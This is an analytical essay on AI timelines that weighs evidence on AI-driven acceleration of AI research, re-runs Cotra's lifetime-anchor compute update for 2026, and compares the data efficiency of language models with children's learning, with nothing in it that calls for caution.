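If models transform any industry, AI development should be the first. AI companies get new models before anyone else, understand them best and have strong reasons to use them. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of its new code, according to a headline relayed in *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (Linford, 2026).

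The share of code written by AI can be a very misleading measure of its contribution to research, though. If programming took half of a team's time and AI cut that to zero, the team would work only twice as fast, because its members would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results.

When METR examined Anthropic's internal data, it also found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) gives these numbers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic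 redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

The finding led some forecasters to expect enormous changes very soon. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Earlier forecasts had often been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

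Others expect much less. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. In October, Epoch AI said that AI could "not yet" automate AI research. Anson Ho, one of its researchers, had earlier tried to automate his own job. The models failed every task he gave them, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

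Phil Trammell of Epoch AI doubts that full automation alone would be enough. Millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results, which might limit their speed.

Much of this disagreement is about whether improvements compound. A laboratory that works twice as fast makes two years' progress in one, which is a large but limited gain. Reaching superintelligence within a year would require each improvement to speed up the next, and nobody has yet observed that for long enough to know whether it will continue. Naam's figures are a good reason for caution because they come from the places where AI should already be most useful.

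### What "did not follow" can mean

The third premise of the argument against the lifetime anchor is that transformative AI has not followed. People can accept this premise for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what the argument shows.

**The models lack necessary abilities.** If this reading is correct, the argument against the sufficiency claim has the premise it needs. The failures on judgement and on Epoch AI's tasks support this reading, because they occurred where people had set the work up for a model and were waiting to see it succeed.

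**The abilities exist, but adoption takes years.** On this view, existing models are capable of transforming the economy but have not done so yet. Before its output changes, a company has to learn what a new model can do, change its procedures, decide who is responsible for mistakes and persuade its customers. American factories took about four decades after the first power stations of the 1880s to get large productivity gains from electric motors, partly because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. AI needs less rebuilding, but it needs chips. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model running at once. The top of that range is about the size of the US workforce, so a hardware shortage might delay the effects of a virtual worker by a few years, but probably not by decades.

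The statistics for 2026 therefore contain almost no information about the models released that autumn, so they are weak evidence against the newest runs. The sufficiency claim is still wrong, because PaLM passed the lifetime figure in 2022 and could not have done an office job however quickly companies reorganised. Far better models still fail at Epoch AI's tasks. If some existing model is good enough, it is more likely to be one of the largest recent ones, trained with perhaps 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. The requirement would then be 300 to 1,000 times the lifetime figure, close to the middle of Cotra's distribution.

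**The transformation has begun and doesn't yet show.** On this reading the premise is simply premature. Exponential growth can remain invisible in a large economy until shortly before it dominates. Suppose AI's work is worth $400 billion a year, which is an invented figure, and grows fourfold each year, as Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending does. Suppose also that this work adds to what people produce instead of replacing it, and that everything else grows by 3%:

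| Year | AI's output at the start | Added by AI during the year | World growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.4 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 4% |
| 2 | $1.6 trillion | $4.8 trillion | 7% |
| 3 | $6.4 trillion | $19.2 trillion | 17% |

An economist looking at the first year would see only a good year for growth. But the same calculation limits how long anyone can use this defence. If growth is still 3% in 2030, then either AI's output in 2026 was much smaller than this or it grew much more slowly afterwards.

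Different readings may be right for different kinds of work. AI has plainly begun to change mathematics and AI research, where a doubling of speed is already a large effect. For most office work, the evidence from 2026 suggests that missing abilities are a better explanation than slow adoption, though the jump in scores between October and November suggests that this could change quickly. The sufficiency claim fails under every reading, because PaLM and GPT-4 have to be explained as well as the models of 2026.

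### If transformative AI arrived in 2030

Suppose a training run of 10^28 FLOP produces transformative AI in 2030. That run would be four orders of magnitude above the human lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP, and a run of 10^29 FLOP would be five above. The middle of Cotra's lifetime hypothesis is near 10^27 FLOP, so the same runs would be one and two orders of magnitude above it.

How far the successful run would exceed human lifetime compute also depends on the brain estimate. The gap would be only two or three orders of magnitude if a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP, the top of Carlsmith's range, and six or seven if it takes 10^22, the bottom.

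These distances would be upper limits on the compute actually required. A rival with better methods might have needed only 10^26 FLOP. And if "arrived" means growth reached 20% in 2030, developers probably trained the model a year or two earlier, with the compute they had then.

A forecast that is off by four or five orders of magnitude in compute may be off by less than a decade, because training compute grows quickly. At fivefold growth a year, it takes just under six years to rise by a factor of 10,000 and a little over seven to rise by a factor of 100,000. Someone who expected transformative AI as soon as PaLM passed the lifetime figure in 2022 would, in this example, have been eight years early.

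## What the lifetime hypothesis predicted and how far the record counts against it

Cotra's lifetime hypothesis is harder to refute than the sufficiency claim because it spreads its probability over a very wide range of compute, most of which lies above 10^24 FLOP. A failed run is strong evidence against amounts of compute below its own, weaker evidence against amounts somewhat above it, and almost no evidence against amounts far above it. In 2020, Cotra calculated how much of her distribution the evidence at the time removed. In a simplified version of her calculation, the raw compute totals of 2026 remove about 68% of the distribution. Adjusting those totals for better algorithms raises that to just over 88%, though some reasonable changes to the method lower the figure.

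### A distribution with its middle at 10^27

Cotra multiplied three quantities:

required compute = brain's FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds × adjustment factor

With the middle value of each, this gives 10^15 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^27 FLOP.

The brain's rate and the adjustment factor are both distributions. For the factor, she used a skewed log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve over the exponent with a longer tail on the high side. Its median is a factor of 1,000 (an exponent of 3) and its standard deviation is about 5 orders of magnitude, so a true value 100,000 times higher or lower than the median would be unremarkable. The brain estimate adds much less uncertainty, since Carlsmith's range extends only two orders of magnitude on either side of 10^15 FLOP/s.

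She summed up the result as about a 50% chance that 1,000 lifetimes' worth of compute would be enough, with a long tail of larger amounts. The hypothesis therefore allows that AlphaStar's compute was enough, and also that the requirement is one nobody could afford for decades.

The lifetime hypothesis makes no direct assumption about model size. Cotra thought the most likely way for it to be true was a model much smaller than a brain, running at 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s, that trained on tasks with feedback every 1 to 10 seconds. She doubted this would work, because it would need a design far more efficient than the one evolution found. The other possibility was a brain-sized model that learned from far less data than the trends implied, but she knew of no plausible way to build one.

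Developers have since tried something very close to the small-model route. GPT-3 uses about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At a human reading speed of a few tokens a second, this is about 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the central estimate for the brain. Pretraining also provides feedback on every token. The runs since 2020 are therefore a fair test of the version of the hypothesis that its author found most plausible.

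### Where the factor of 1,000 came from

Model size was another of Cotra's reasons, besides the extra experience that machines need, the cost of manufactured things and the knowledge that babies may be born with. She thought a transformative model might have to do about ten times as much arithmetic per second as a brain. A model that does more arithmetic usually has more parameters, and so needs more training data. Ten times the arithmetic per second and about ten times the data would together raise training compute by a factor of about 100.

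The arguments about size and experience alone give a factor of about 1,000. Multiplying ten times the brain's rate by the roughly 100 lifetimes of reading in GPT-3's training text gives 1,000. Using the roughly 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft that AlphaStar played instead gives 100,000. Cotra didn't do this calculation. GPT-3 and AlphaStar also fell far short of being transformative, so if anything they suggest that 1,000 was too low for the methods of the time.

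The argument from manufacturing is much weaker. Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisers, compared human technology with its natural counterparts and found that human products typically took 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra leaned towards the higher range.

Byrnes objected in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that this counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already translated neurons and synapses into the arithmetic that a computer would need to do their job, so any awkwardness in imitating a brain on silicon is part of the 10^15 FLOP/s. Byrnes illustrated the point with electricity:

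1. A brain runs on about 20 watts.
2. A computer performing 10^15 FLOP/s might use 200,000 watts, which makes it 10,000 times less efficient.
3. If someone then added a further factor of 1,000 because human products are generally worse than natural ones, the computer would need 200 million watts.

The last step is a mistake, because the 200,000-watt figure is already for a human-made product. The numbers depend on the chip, and Byrnes later noted that his efficiency figure might be well off, but this objection doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

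The objection defeats the manufacturing argument if that argument is about hardware, but not the argument from experience, because Carlsmith's rate per second doesn't account for a machine needing a hundred times as many seconds to learn the same thing. Byrnes avoided this by assuming that future machines would use a learning algorithm like the brain's, and so would learn from about as much experience as people do. He then expected a factor well below 1, since running such an algorithm directly should take less arithmetic than simulating the neurons. Similarly, his laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds but would take vastly longer to do it by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

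That hypothesis differs from Cotra's, which assumes the algorithms of 2020 or modest improvements on them. Applying his low factor to existing algorithms would make the record count more heavily against the lifetime hypothesis, because the middle of the distribution would lie below the compute used in runs that developers have already completed.

David Schneider-Joseph raised another problem in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that machines were 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and a V100 chip with a brain. Schneider-Joseph argued that these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they revealed very little about machine learning in 2020. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this.

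He meant a different adjustment from the factor of 1,000. His 2.5 orders of magnitude fit Christiano's range for running costs, which is relevant to how much arithmetic a finished model needs per second. Cotra's central estimate for that was only ten times the brain's rate. But the lifetime factor draws on the same set of comparisons, through manufacturing costs, and his criticism is right there because the energy needed to build a solar panel doesn't indicate how quickly a neural network learns.

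The chip is a partial exception, since a V100 does thousands of times more arithmetic per watt than a processor from 2000. But that is progress in hardware, and a total in FLOP doesn't depend on how much electricity the chips use. This criticism doesn't undermine the argument from experience either, because that argument relies on models that were actually trained in 2019 and 2020.

This leaves a rough case for a factor of at least 1,000 with the methods of 2020, based mainly on how much data those methods needed. It would be hard to defend choosing 1,000 over 100 or 100,000, though the wide spread of the distribution partly makes up for this.

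### The update Cotra made in 2020

Cotra's first version of the distribution gave a substantial probability to amounts of compute that companies could already buy. She thought that if so little compute were enough, one of those companies would already have trained a transformative model. She called this the "efficient markets" argument, after the economic theory that prices reflect what people know, which implies that obvious opportunities for profit don't last long.

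She turned the argument into a rule. For a required amount of 10^x FLOP, the share of the original probability that she kept was:

- 0, if x is below 23
- (x − 23) ÷ 4, if x is between 23 and 27
- 1, if x is above 27

She kept a quarter of the probability at 10^24 FLOP, half at 10^25, and three quarters at 10^26. The upper limit reflects the price, since 10^27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion at AlphaStar's rate of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The fact that nobody had spent that much on an unproven idea was poor evidence that it wouldn't work.

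The rule removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability distribution and moved its median from about 10^27 to about 10^28 FLOP. Among Cotra's other hypotheses, it removed about 10% of the distribution that required the least compute and less than 5% of each of the rest.

Most of those others concern neural networks about as large as a brain. To estimate their training compute, she multiplied the arithmetic a model does per second by the number of lessons it needs and the length of each lesson. She called this length the horizon length, meaning how much experience a model needs before it learns whether a change improved it. For example, for a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, she assumed a horizon of one hour and a speed of 10^11 FLOP/s. With about 6 × 10^10 lessons, the total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand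 times more compute, and horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one human lifetime of computation | 10^27, or 10^28 after the update | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
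| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than any of them predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra set the 5% weight by judgement, not by formula. She described the markets argument as almost a factor of 2 against the lifetime hypothesis, but removing 30% leaves 70%, a factor of only 1.4. The rest of her scepticism came mainly from the evidence that machines need many more examples than people to learn a comparable task.

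She also thought the hypothesis implied an implausibly sudden change. If a slightly larger run could produce a transformative model, the world economy would jump from growing by 3% a year to growing by 30%, and AI in 2020 was adding too little value for that to be believable. This objection is weaker now, because AI has since gone through several intermediate stages and a transformative model would follow years of increasingly useful ones.

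The markets argument looks less reliable in hindsight. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $210 million in 2020. Large companies could have paid that, and a model as good as GPT-4 would have been very valuable, yet nobody had trained one. Researchers lacked some of the necessary know-how, but Cotra's hypotheses allowed them a few years to develop it. So the lack of a valuable model at an affordable scale was not strong evidence that the scale was too small.

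By 2026, companies had trained models at every scale from 10^24 to about 10^27 FLOP, so the argument could rely on the results of those runs instead of on what companies would have done.

### Repeating the update for 2026

The following calculation applies Cotra's 2020 rule but replaces her right-skewed distribution over the exponent with a simpler normal distribution, with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 4. That standard deviation is slightly smaller than hers, but the low side of a right-skewed distribution is also narrower, and that is the side her rule applied to.

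Under that rule, the simplified curve behaves as follows:

1. 15.9% of the probability lies below 10^23 FLOP, and the rule removes all of it.
2. 34.1% lies between 10^23 and 10^27. The rule removes 15.7 percentage points of this and keeps 18.4.
3. The remaining 50% lies above 10^27 and stays.

The total removed is 15.9 + 15.7 = 31.6%, close to the 30% that Cotra reported. A curve of the same width centred on 10^31, the median of her short-horizon hypothesis, loses 7.5%, compared with the figure of about 10% she reported. The simplification is therefore accurate enough to show roughly the effect of newer evidence.

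For 2026, the largest run is about 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^23. Moving the whole rule up by four orders of magnitude puts the cutoff at 10^27 and the end of the fade at 10^31:

1. 50% of the probability lies below 10^27 and disappears.
2. 34.1% lies between 10^27 and 10^31. The rule removes 18.4 points and keeps 15.7.
3. 15.9% lies above 10^31 and stays.

This removes 68.4%. It replaces the 2020 update and shouldn't be added to it, because the new cutoff covers everything the old one did.

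But the hypothesis is about what 2020 algorithms would need, and a run in 2026 gets more out of each FLOP. The fairer measure is 2020-equivalent compute, which is the compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match a later run. At a threefold gain each year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI's data, six years of progress multiply a run's total by 3^6, or 729. A run of 10^27 FLOP then counts as 7 × 10^29, which rounds to 10^30. With the cutoff there and the fade ending at 10^34:

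1. 77.3% of the probability lies below 10^30 and disappears.
2. 18.7% lies between 10^30 and 10^34. The rule removes 11.2 points and keeps 7.5.
3. 4% lies above 10^34 and stays.

This removes 88.5%, leaving little more than a tenth of the original hypothesis.

Several of the choices behind that figure are open to dispute, especially the length of the fade. In 2020, four orders of magnitude separated a $1 million run from a $10 billion one, and a company might conceivably have paid for either. In 2026, at $2 per chip-hour, a dollar buys about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $2 billion. A run 10,000 times larger would cost nearly $19 trillion, or about 15% of the world's annual output. Nobody could have paid for that, so its absence is not evidence. A fade of one order of magnitude, up to a run costing about $19 billion, is much easier to justify.

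The conversion to 2020 algorithms may also overstate the case against the hypothesis. Cotra allowed for two to five years of work on a training method, so her estimate already included some of the improvements since 2020. With three years of progress instead of six, the conversion multiplies a run's total by 27.

| Change to the calculation | Share of the lifetime hypothesis removed |
|---|---|
| None | 88.5% |
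| End the fade one order of magnitude above the cutoff | 81% |
| Count three years of algorithmic progress instead of six | 79% |
| Make the upper half of the curve half as wide again, to imitate Cotra's skew | 79% |
| All three of the changes above | 62% |
| Set the cutoff by Grok-3, leaving out the runs of 2026 | 83% |
| Use the 30% annual algorithmic progress that Cotra roughly assumed | 74% |
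| Use an adjustment factor of 100,000 instead of 1,000 | 76% |
| Use an adjustment factor of 10 | 95% |

The Grok-3 row is for readers who think it is too soon to judge the newest models, which have had almost no time to affect the economy. That change makes only a modest difference. Combining three changes, each of them reasonable, makes a larger one. So the record removes between three fifths and nine tenths of the lifetime hypothesis, and the precise 88.5% shouldn't carry much weight.

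### A rival centred on 10^34

A hypothesis that loses most of its probability becomes less likely only if its rivals lose a smaller share of theirs, so we need another curve for comparison. A curve with the same standard deviation of 4 and a mean of 34 is close to Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis, the one she gave the most weight.

| Evidence | Cutoff and end of fade (FLOP) | Removed from the lifetime curve | Removed from the rival |
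|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10^23 and 10^27 | 31.6% | 1.5% |
| 2026, raw compute | 10^27 and 10^31 | 68.4% | 11.5% |
| 2026, 2020-equivalent compute | 10^30 and 10^34 | 88.5% | 31.6% |

After adjustment for better algorithms, the rival hypothesis in 2026 is in the same position as the lifetime hypothesis was in 2020. It has lost about a third of its probability, all from the lower half of its distribution.

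Bayes' rule turns these losses into a new weight. It multiplies the old weight of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the new evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Cotra's 5% already includes the evidence of 2020, so only the losses since then should count:

1. The lifetime curve went from 68.4% surviving to 11.5%, so it kept 0.168 of what it had.
2. The rival went from 98.5% surviving to 68.4%, so it kept 0.695.
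3. If the lifetime hypothesis starts at 5% and the rival gets the other 95%, the products are 5 × 0.168 = 0.84 and 95 × 0.695 = 66.0.
4. The new weight of the lifetime hypothesis is 0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 66.0), or about 1.3%.

With raw compute, the same steps give 2.6%. Someone who started at 50% would end up at about 19% with the adjustment and 34% without it. The runs have therefore cut the odds of the lifetime hypothesis to between a quarter and a half of what they were, which is real evidence against it but nowhere near a refutation. The main reasons to give it a low weight today are the ones Cotra already had for doing so in 2020.

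Combining all the alternatives into one curve is crude. The evolution hypothesis, with its median of 10^41, has lost almost nothing. A curve centred on the short-horizon median of 10^31 loses about 60% after adjustment, nearly as much as the lifetime hypothesis does under the more cautious assumptions. The record counts against every forecast that transformative AI would need relatively little compute, and the lifetime hypothesis gives the lowest estimate among them.

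### Why the right tail survives

No run can remove the probability that lies far above its own compute, and some always remains because a bell curve never reaches zero. Cotra's curve falls off especially slowly on the high side. If developers eventually reached 10^35 FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute without producing transformative AI, the simplified lifetime curve would still have about 0.8% of its original probability left, even with a generous fade, and a skewed curve would have more. Each further order of magnitude also costs ten times as much unless chips or algorithms improve, so at some point developers could no longer afford to test the probability that remains.

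The remaining forecast has little to do with human lifetimes, though. After the adjusted 2026 update, half of the remaining probability lies above roughly 2 × 10^33 FLOP. With 2026 algorithms, that would be about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute of the largest runs so far. The 2 × 10^33 figure is two billion times the lifetime figure and close to the median that Cotra reached by counting the bytes in the human genome. A forecaster could expect a requirement of that size without having any opinion about how much a child's brain computes.

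A successful run would also now be little evidence for the lifetime hypothesis. Its bell curve crosses the rival's at 10^30.5 FLOP, halfway between their means, so a success would favor the lifetime hypothesis only if it used less compute than that. The largest runs of 2026 are already at about 10^30 FLOP in 2020-equivalent terms. If a run of 10^28 FLOP produced transformative AI in 2030, ten years of threefold annual progress would make it equivalent to 6 × 10^32 FLOP, which is about 2.7 times as probable under the rival as under the lifetime hypothesis.

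## How far current algorithms fall short of human learning

The largest training runs have used hundreds of times the lifetime compute figure. This doesn't show that current algorithms are hundreds of times less efficient than a brain, because the shortfall depends on the resource and the skill. In the case of text, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by age 13. In small experiments, researchers have cut the text a model needs by a factor of 5 to 13, mostly by using far more compute. Once trained, models can also learn some new tasks from a few examples, much as people can.

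### Compute efficiency and data efficiency

Compute efficiency is how much a learner achieves with a given amount of arithmetic, and data efficiency is how much it achieves with a given amount of experience. A learner can be good at one and poor at the other because training compute is roughly the learner's size multiplied by its amount of experience, so a small learner with a lot of experience can use as much compute as a large learner with little.

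| | Llama 3.1 405B | Human brain to age 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable connections | 4 × 10^11 parameters | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses |
| Experience | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 10^9 seconds |
| Experience per connection | about 40 tokens | 0.000001 to 0.00001 seconds |
| Total compute | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | about 10^24 FLOP |

The totals differ by a factor of 36, but experience per connection differs by a factor of several million, because Llama is much smaller than a brain and learns from much more data. A synapse isn't exactly a parameter, and a second of life contains more than one token's worth of information, but no plausible conversion would remove a difference that large.

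Developers could build something closer to the brain's proportions without spending more. A model with 10^14 parameters that trained on 10^9 tokens would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice as much as GPT-3. It would also be a bad model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a standard formula that shows why:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to results. E is the error that no model can remove. Making N enormous shrinks the middle term almost to nothing but does not change the last term, which is large when D is only a billion tokens.

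The same division explains the gap between two of Cotra's anchors. Her short-horizon hypothesis has a median of 10^31 FLOP, seven orders of magnitude above the lifetime figure. Cotra assumed a model running at about 10^16 FLOP/s with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than a brain has synapses. Dividing 10^31 by 10^16 gives 10^15 seconds of experience, or a million lifetimes. The model's higher FLOP/s therefore accounts for one of the seven orders of magnitude, and the extra experience accounts for the other six.

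### Words heard and words read

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, according to research cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). By age 13, that is 26 to 91 million words, which researchers usually round up to 100 million.

Llama's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words at three quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, or 7.5 trillion at two tokens per word. The model was therefore trained on between 75,000 and 110,000 times as many words as the child heard.

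Even a 32-year-old who has heard 7 million words a year since birth, and has read for an hour a day at four words a second since age 10, has taken in only about 340 million words. Llama was trained on more than 20,000 times as many.

Cotra's estimate that GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes of text is much lower than these ratios because it assumes a different reader. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens are 1,500 to 2,250 times a 13-year-old's 100 million words. They fill only 100 lifetimes if each lifetime is a billion seconds of reading at about three tokens a second, starting at birth and never sleeping. Even by that standard, Llama was trained on 5,000 lifetimes of text.

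The word count is the better measure for language because it reflects how much language people receive. It leaves out everything a child sees, touches and tries, so it is a poor measure of experience in general.

### Models trained on a child's budget

The most direct way to study the gap is to give a model only as much text as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits training text to 100 million words in its "Strict" track and 10 million in "Strict-Small". *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023), an entry in the first round, describes the larger limit as modelled on how many words children typically hear by age 13. The organisers' standard collection includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles.

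*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. For the first time, the organisers also limited how many words a model could see in training, counting repeats, to 1 billion in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one, or ten passes through the full text allowance. A child doesn't hear the same conversation hundreds of times, and in 2024 entrants with more computing power had gained an advantage by repeating the text more often.

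Another track let a model learn from a larger one, which could correct its writing or grade it. The scores below are averages over the language tasks:

| Track | Best new entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict-Small, 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Interaction with a larger model, 100 million words | 54.4 | 54.1 |

In the Strict track, no new entry beat the organisers' version of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning design. Ten times more text raised the best score by less than five points, and Charpentier and colleagues did not find a strong relationship between training compute and performance in either of the text-only tracks.

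The models did very well at grammar. One test presents pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical point and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. Some models trained on 100 million words scored about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of the trillions of words used in ordinary training therefore seem unnecessary for learning grammar.

The models did much worse at understanding. They scored below both Llama and people on a set of reading and reasoning tasks, and only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing on a test of everyday knowledge. Another study at the same workshop tested whether models notice when a speaker is being irrelevant or uninformative, and found that models trained on 100 million words performed well below children.

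The contest's early results looked better than this. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first round's winners outscored Llama 2, which was trained on vastly more text. But the contest mainly tests what a small model could be expected to learn. In 2025, the organisers left out new tasks that a model couldn't reasonably learn from the BabyLM text. That is sensible for a contest about child-sized data, but it means the scores don't measure most of what a large model learns from the rest of its training text.

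The fourth BabyLM round kept both word limits and added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The new track should help show whether the good grammar results depend on English.

### Spending compute to save data

BabyLM now limits training compute as well as training text. Other researchers fix the amount of text and let compute grow, to test whether a large amount of compute can make up for a small amount of text.

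The obvious approach is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a 2023 result that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but the gains fade quickly after that. Eventually the model starts to overfit, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, gave models 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They then made two changes:

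1. They increased weight decay, a constant pull on the parameters towards zero that discourages memorising. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one.
2. They trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a technique known as ensembling. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any member.

Kim and colleagues estimated that both changes together, extrapolated to unlimited model size and number of models, would reduce the data needed by a factor of 5.17 compared with the standard method. Their fits suggest that this advantage would persist at larger data budgets.

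The saving in data takes a lot of compute. Compute-efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so 200 million tokens would train a model of 10 million parameters in a single pass. The tuned model has 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times as many, and made eight passes over the data, so it took 1,120 times as much compute. That figure covers only one member of an ensemble.

Their results also bear on the brain-shaped model above. With the stronger weight decay, they fitted the loss of a single model on 200 million tokens as

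loss = 3.43 + 0.05 ÷ N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. At 1.4 billion parameters this gives about 3.47, and at any larger size it can fall only to 3.43. If the formula held that far, a model with as many parameters as a brain has synapses would therefore be barely better than the one they trained. Ensembling lowered the limit to 3.27, so 3.43 is a limit of the method and not of the text. But nobody has yet found a way to make a brain-sized model learn well from so little.

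In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, slightly less text than the 100 million words a 13-year-old has encountered. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the training steps in a single run and saved a copy each time the model settled, rather than training separate models from scratch. Each later copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before it. A final step set the weight given to each copy's predictions.

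After 256 passes through the text, this approach did as well as a standard model trained on about 12 times as much data. After 960 passes, the factor had risen only to 12.9, so the approach seems to be running into diminishing returns. If the standard model were the same size and read its larger dataset once, the 960 passes would take about 75 times as much compute as training the standard model.

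A factor of 12.9 means the model did as well as an ordinary one trained on about 1.3 billion tokens, which is still weak. On an easy multiple-choice test of school science, it answered 49% of questions correctly, while guessing would give about 25%. A 13-year-old would probably do much better.

The reduction in data can be larger when a model has already been trained. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Their ensemble, trained on 4 billion tokens, beat the usual method using all 73 billion.

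All the experiments that train models from scratch are far smaller than commercial training runs. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) covers models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens, and warns that the best results with unlimited compute can require an impractical number of sequential training steps. Extra chips don't solve that, because each step can't start until the previous one finishes.

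Other training methods may do better. Diffusion language models learn by restoring partly corrupted text. They resist overfitting much better than models that predict the next token, according to research summarised in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). A diffusion model also had the best language score among new entries in BabyLM's Strict track.

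### Learning from examples in the prompt

Comparing a model's whole training with a child's early years is reasonable, because both start with little knowledge. But an adult learning a new card game already knows what cards, turns and winning are, so the right comparison is instead with how fast a trained model learns something new. Models do much better at that than at learning from scratch.

A large language model can often do an unfamiliar task correctly after seeing a few examples in its prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. A model can also use an invented word sensibly after reading one definition. A person would need about as many examples, so the gap in data efficiency nearly disappears for tasks like these.

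Models need a lot of text to acquire in-context learning, though. The BabyLM organisers wanted to replace some of their tests with prompts and found that 100 million words were too few for in-context learning to work reliably. They cite earlier research on a network mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. This mechanism appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than ten times what a 13-year-old has heard, yet children can learn from a demonstration long before that age.

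A model loses what it learns in context once the prompt is gone, unless a developer trains on it or software stores it and supplies it again. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) contrasts this with people, who learn over periods ranging from seconds to years without separate phases for training and use. Someone who learns a company's filing system on Monday still knows it on Friday, while a model may need to reread the instructions each time. Rereading takes little time or compute for a filing system, but it isn't clear that it would work for a skill that takes months of practice.

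### The threefold annual gain

The gap changes over time because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The conversion to 2020-equivalent compute uses a threefold annual rate of progress, which comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI.

They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard collections of text, mainly Wikipedia articles and newspaper stories. Then they changed the loss formula so that each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

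1. A model's effective size is its number of parameters multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its publication date.
2. Its effective data is its number of tokens multiplied by another such factor.
3. The fit to the 231 models determines how fast each factor grows.
4. Because compute is proportional to size times data, the two growth rates add up to a rate for compute.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold improvement a year (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). The published version by Ho and colleagues gives a very wide 90% interval for the halving time, from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold.

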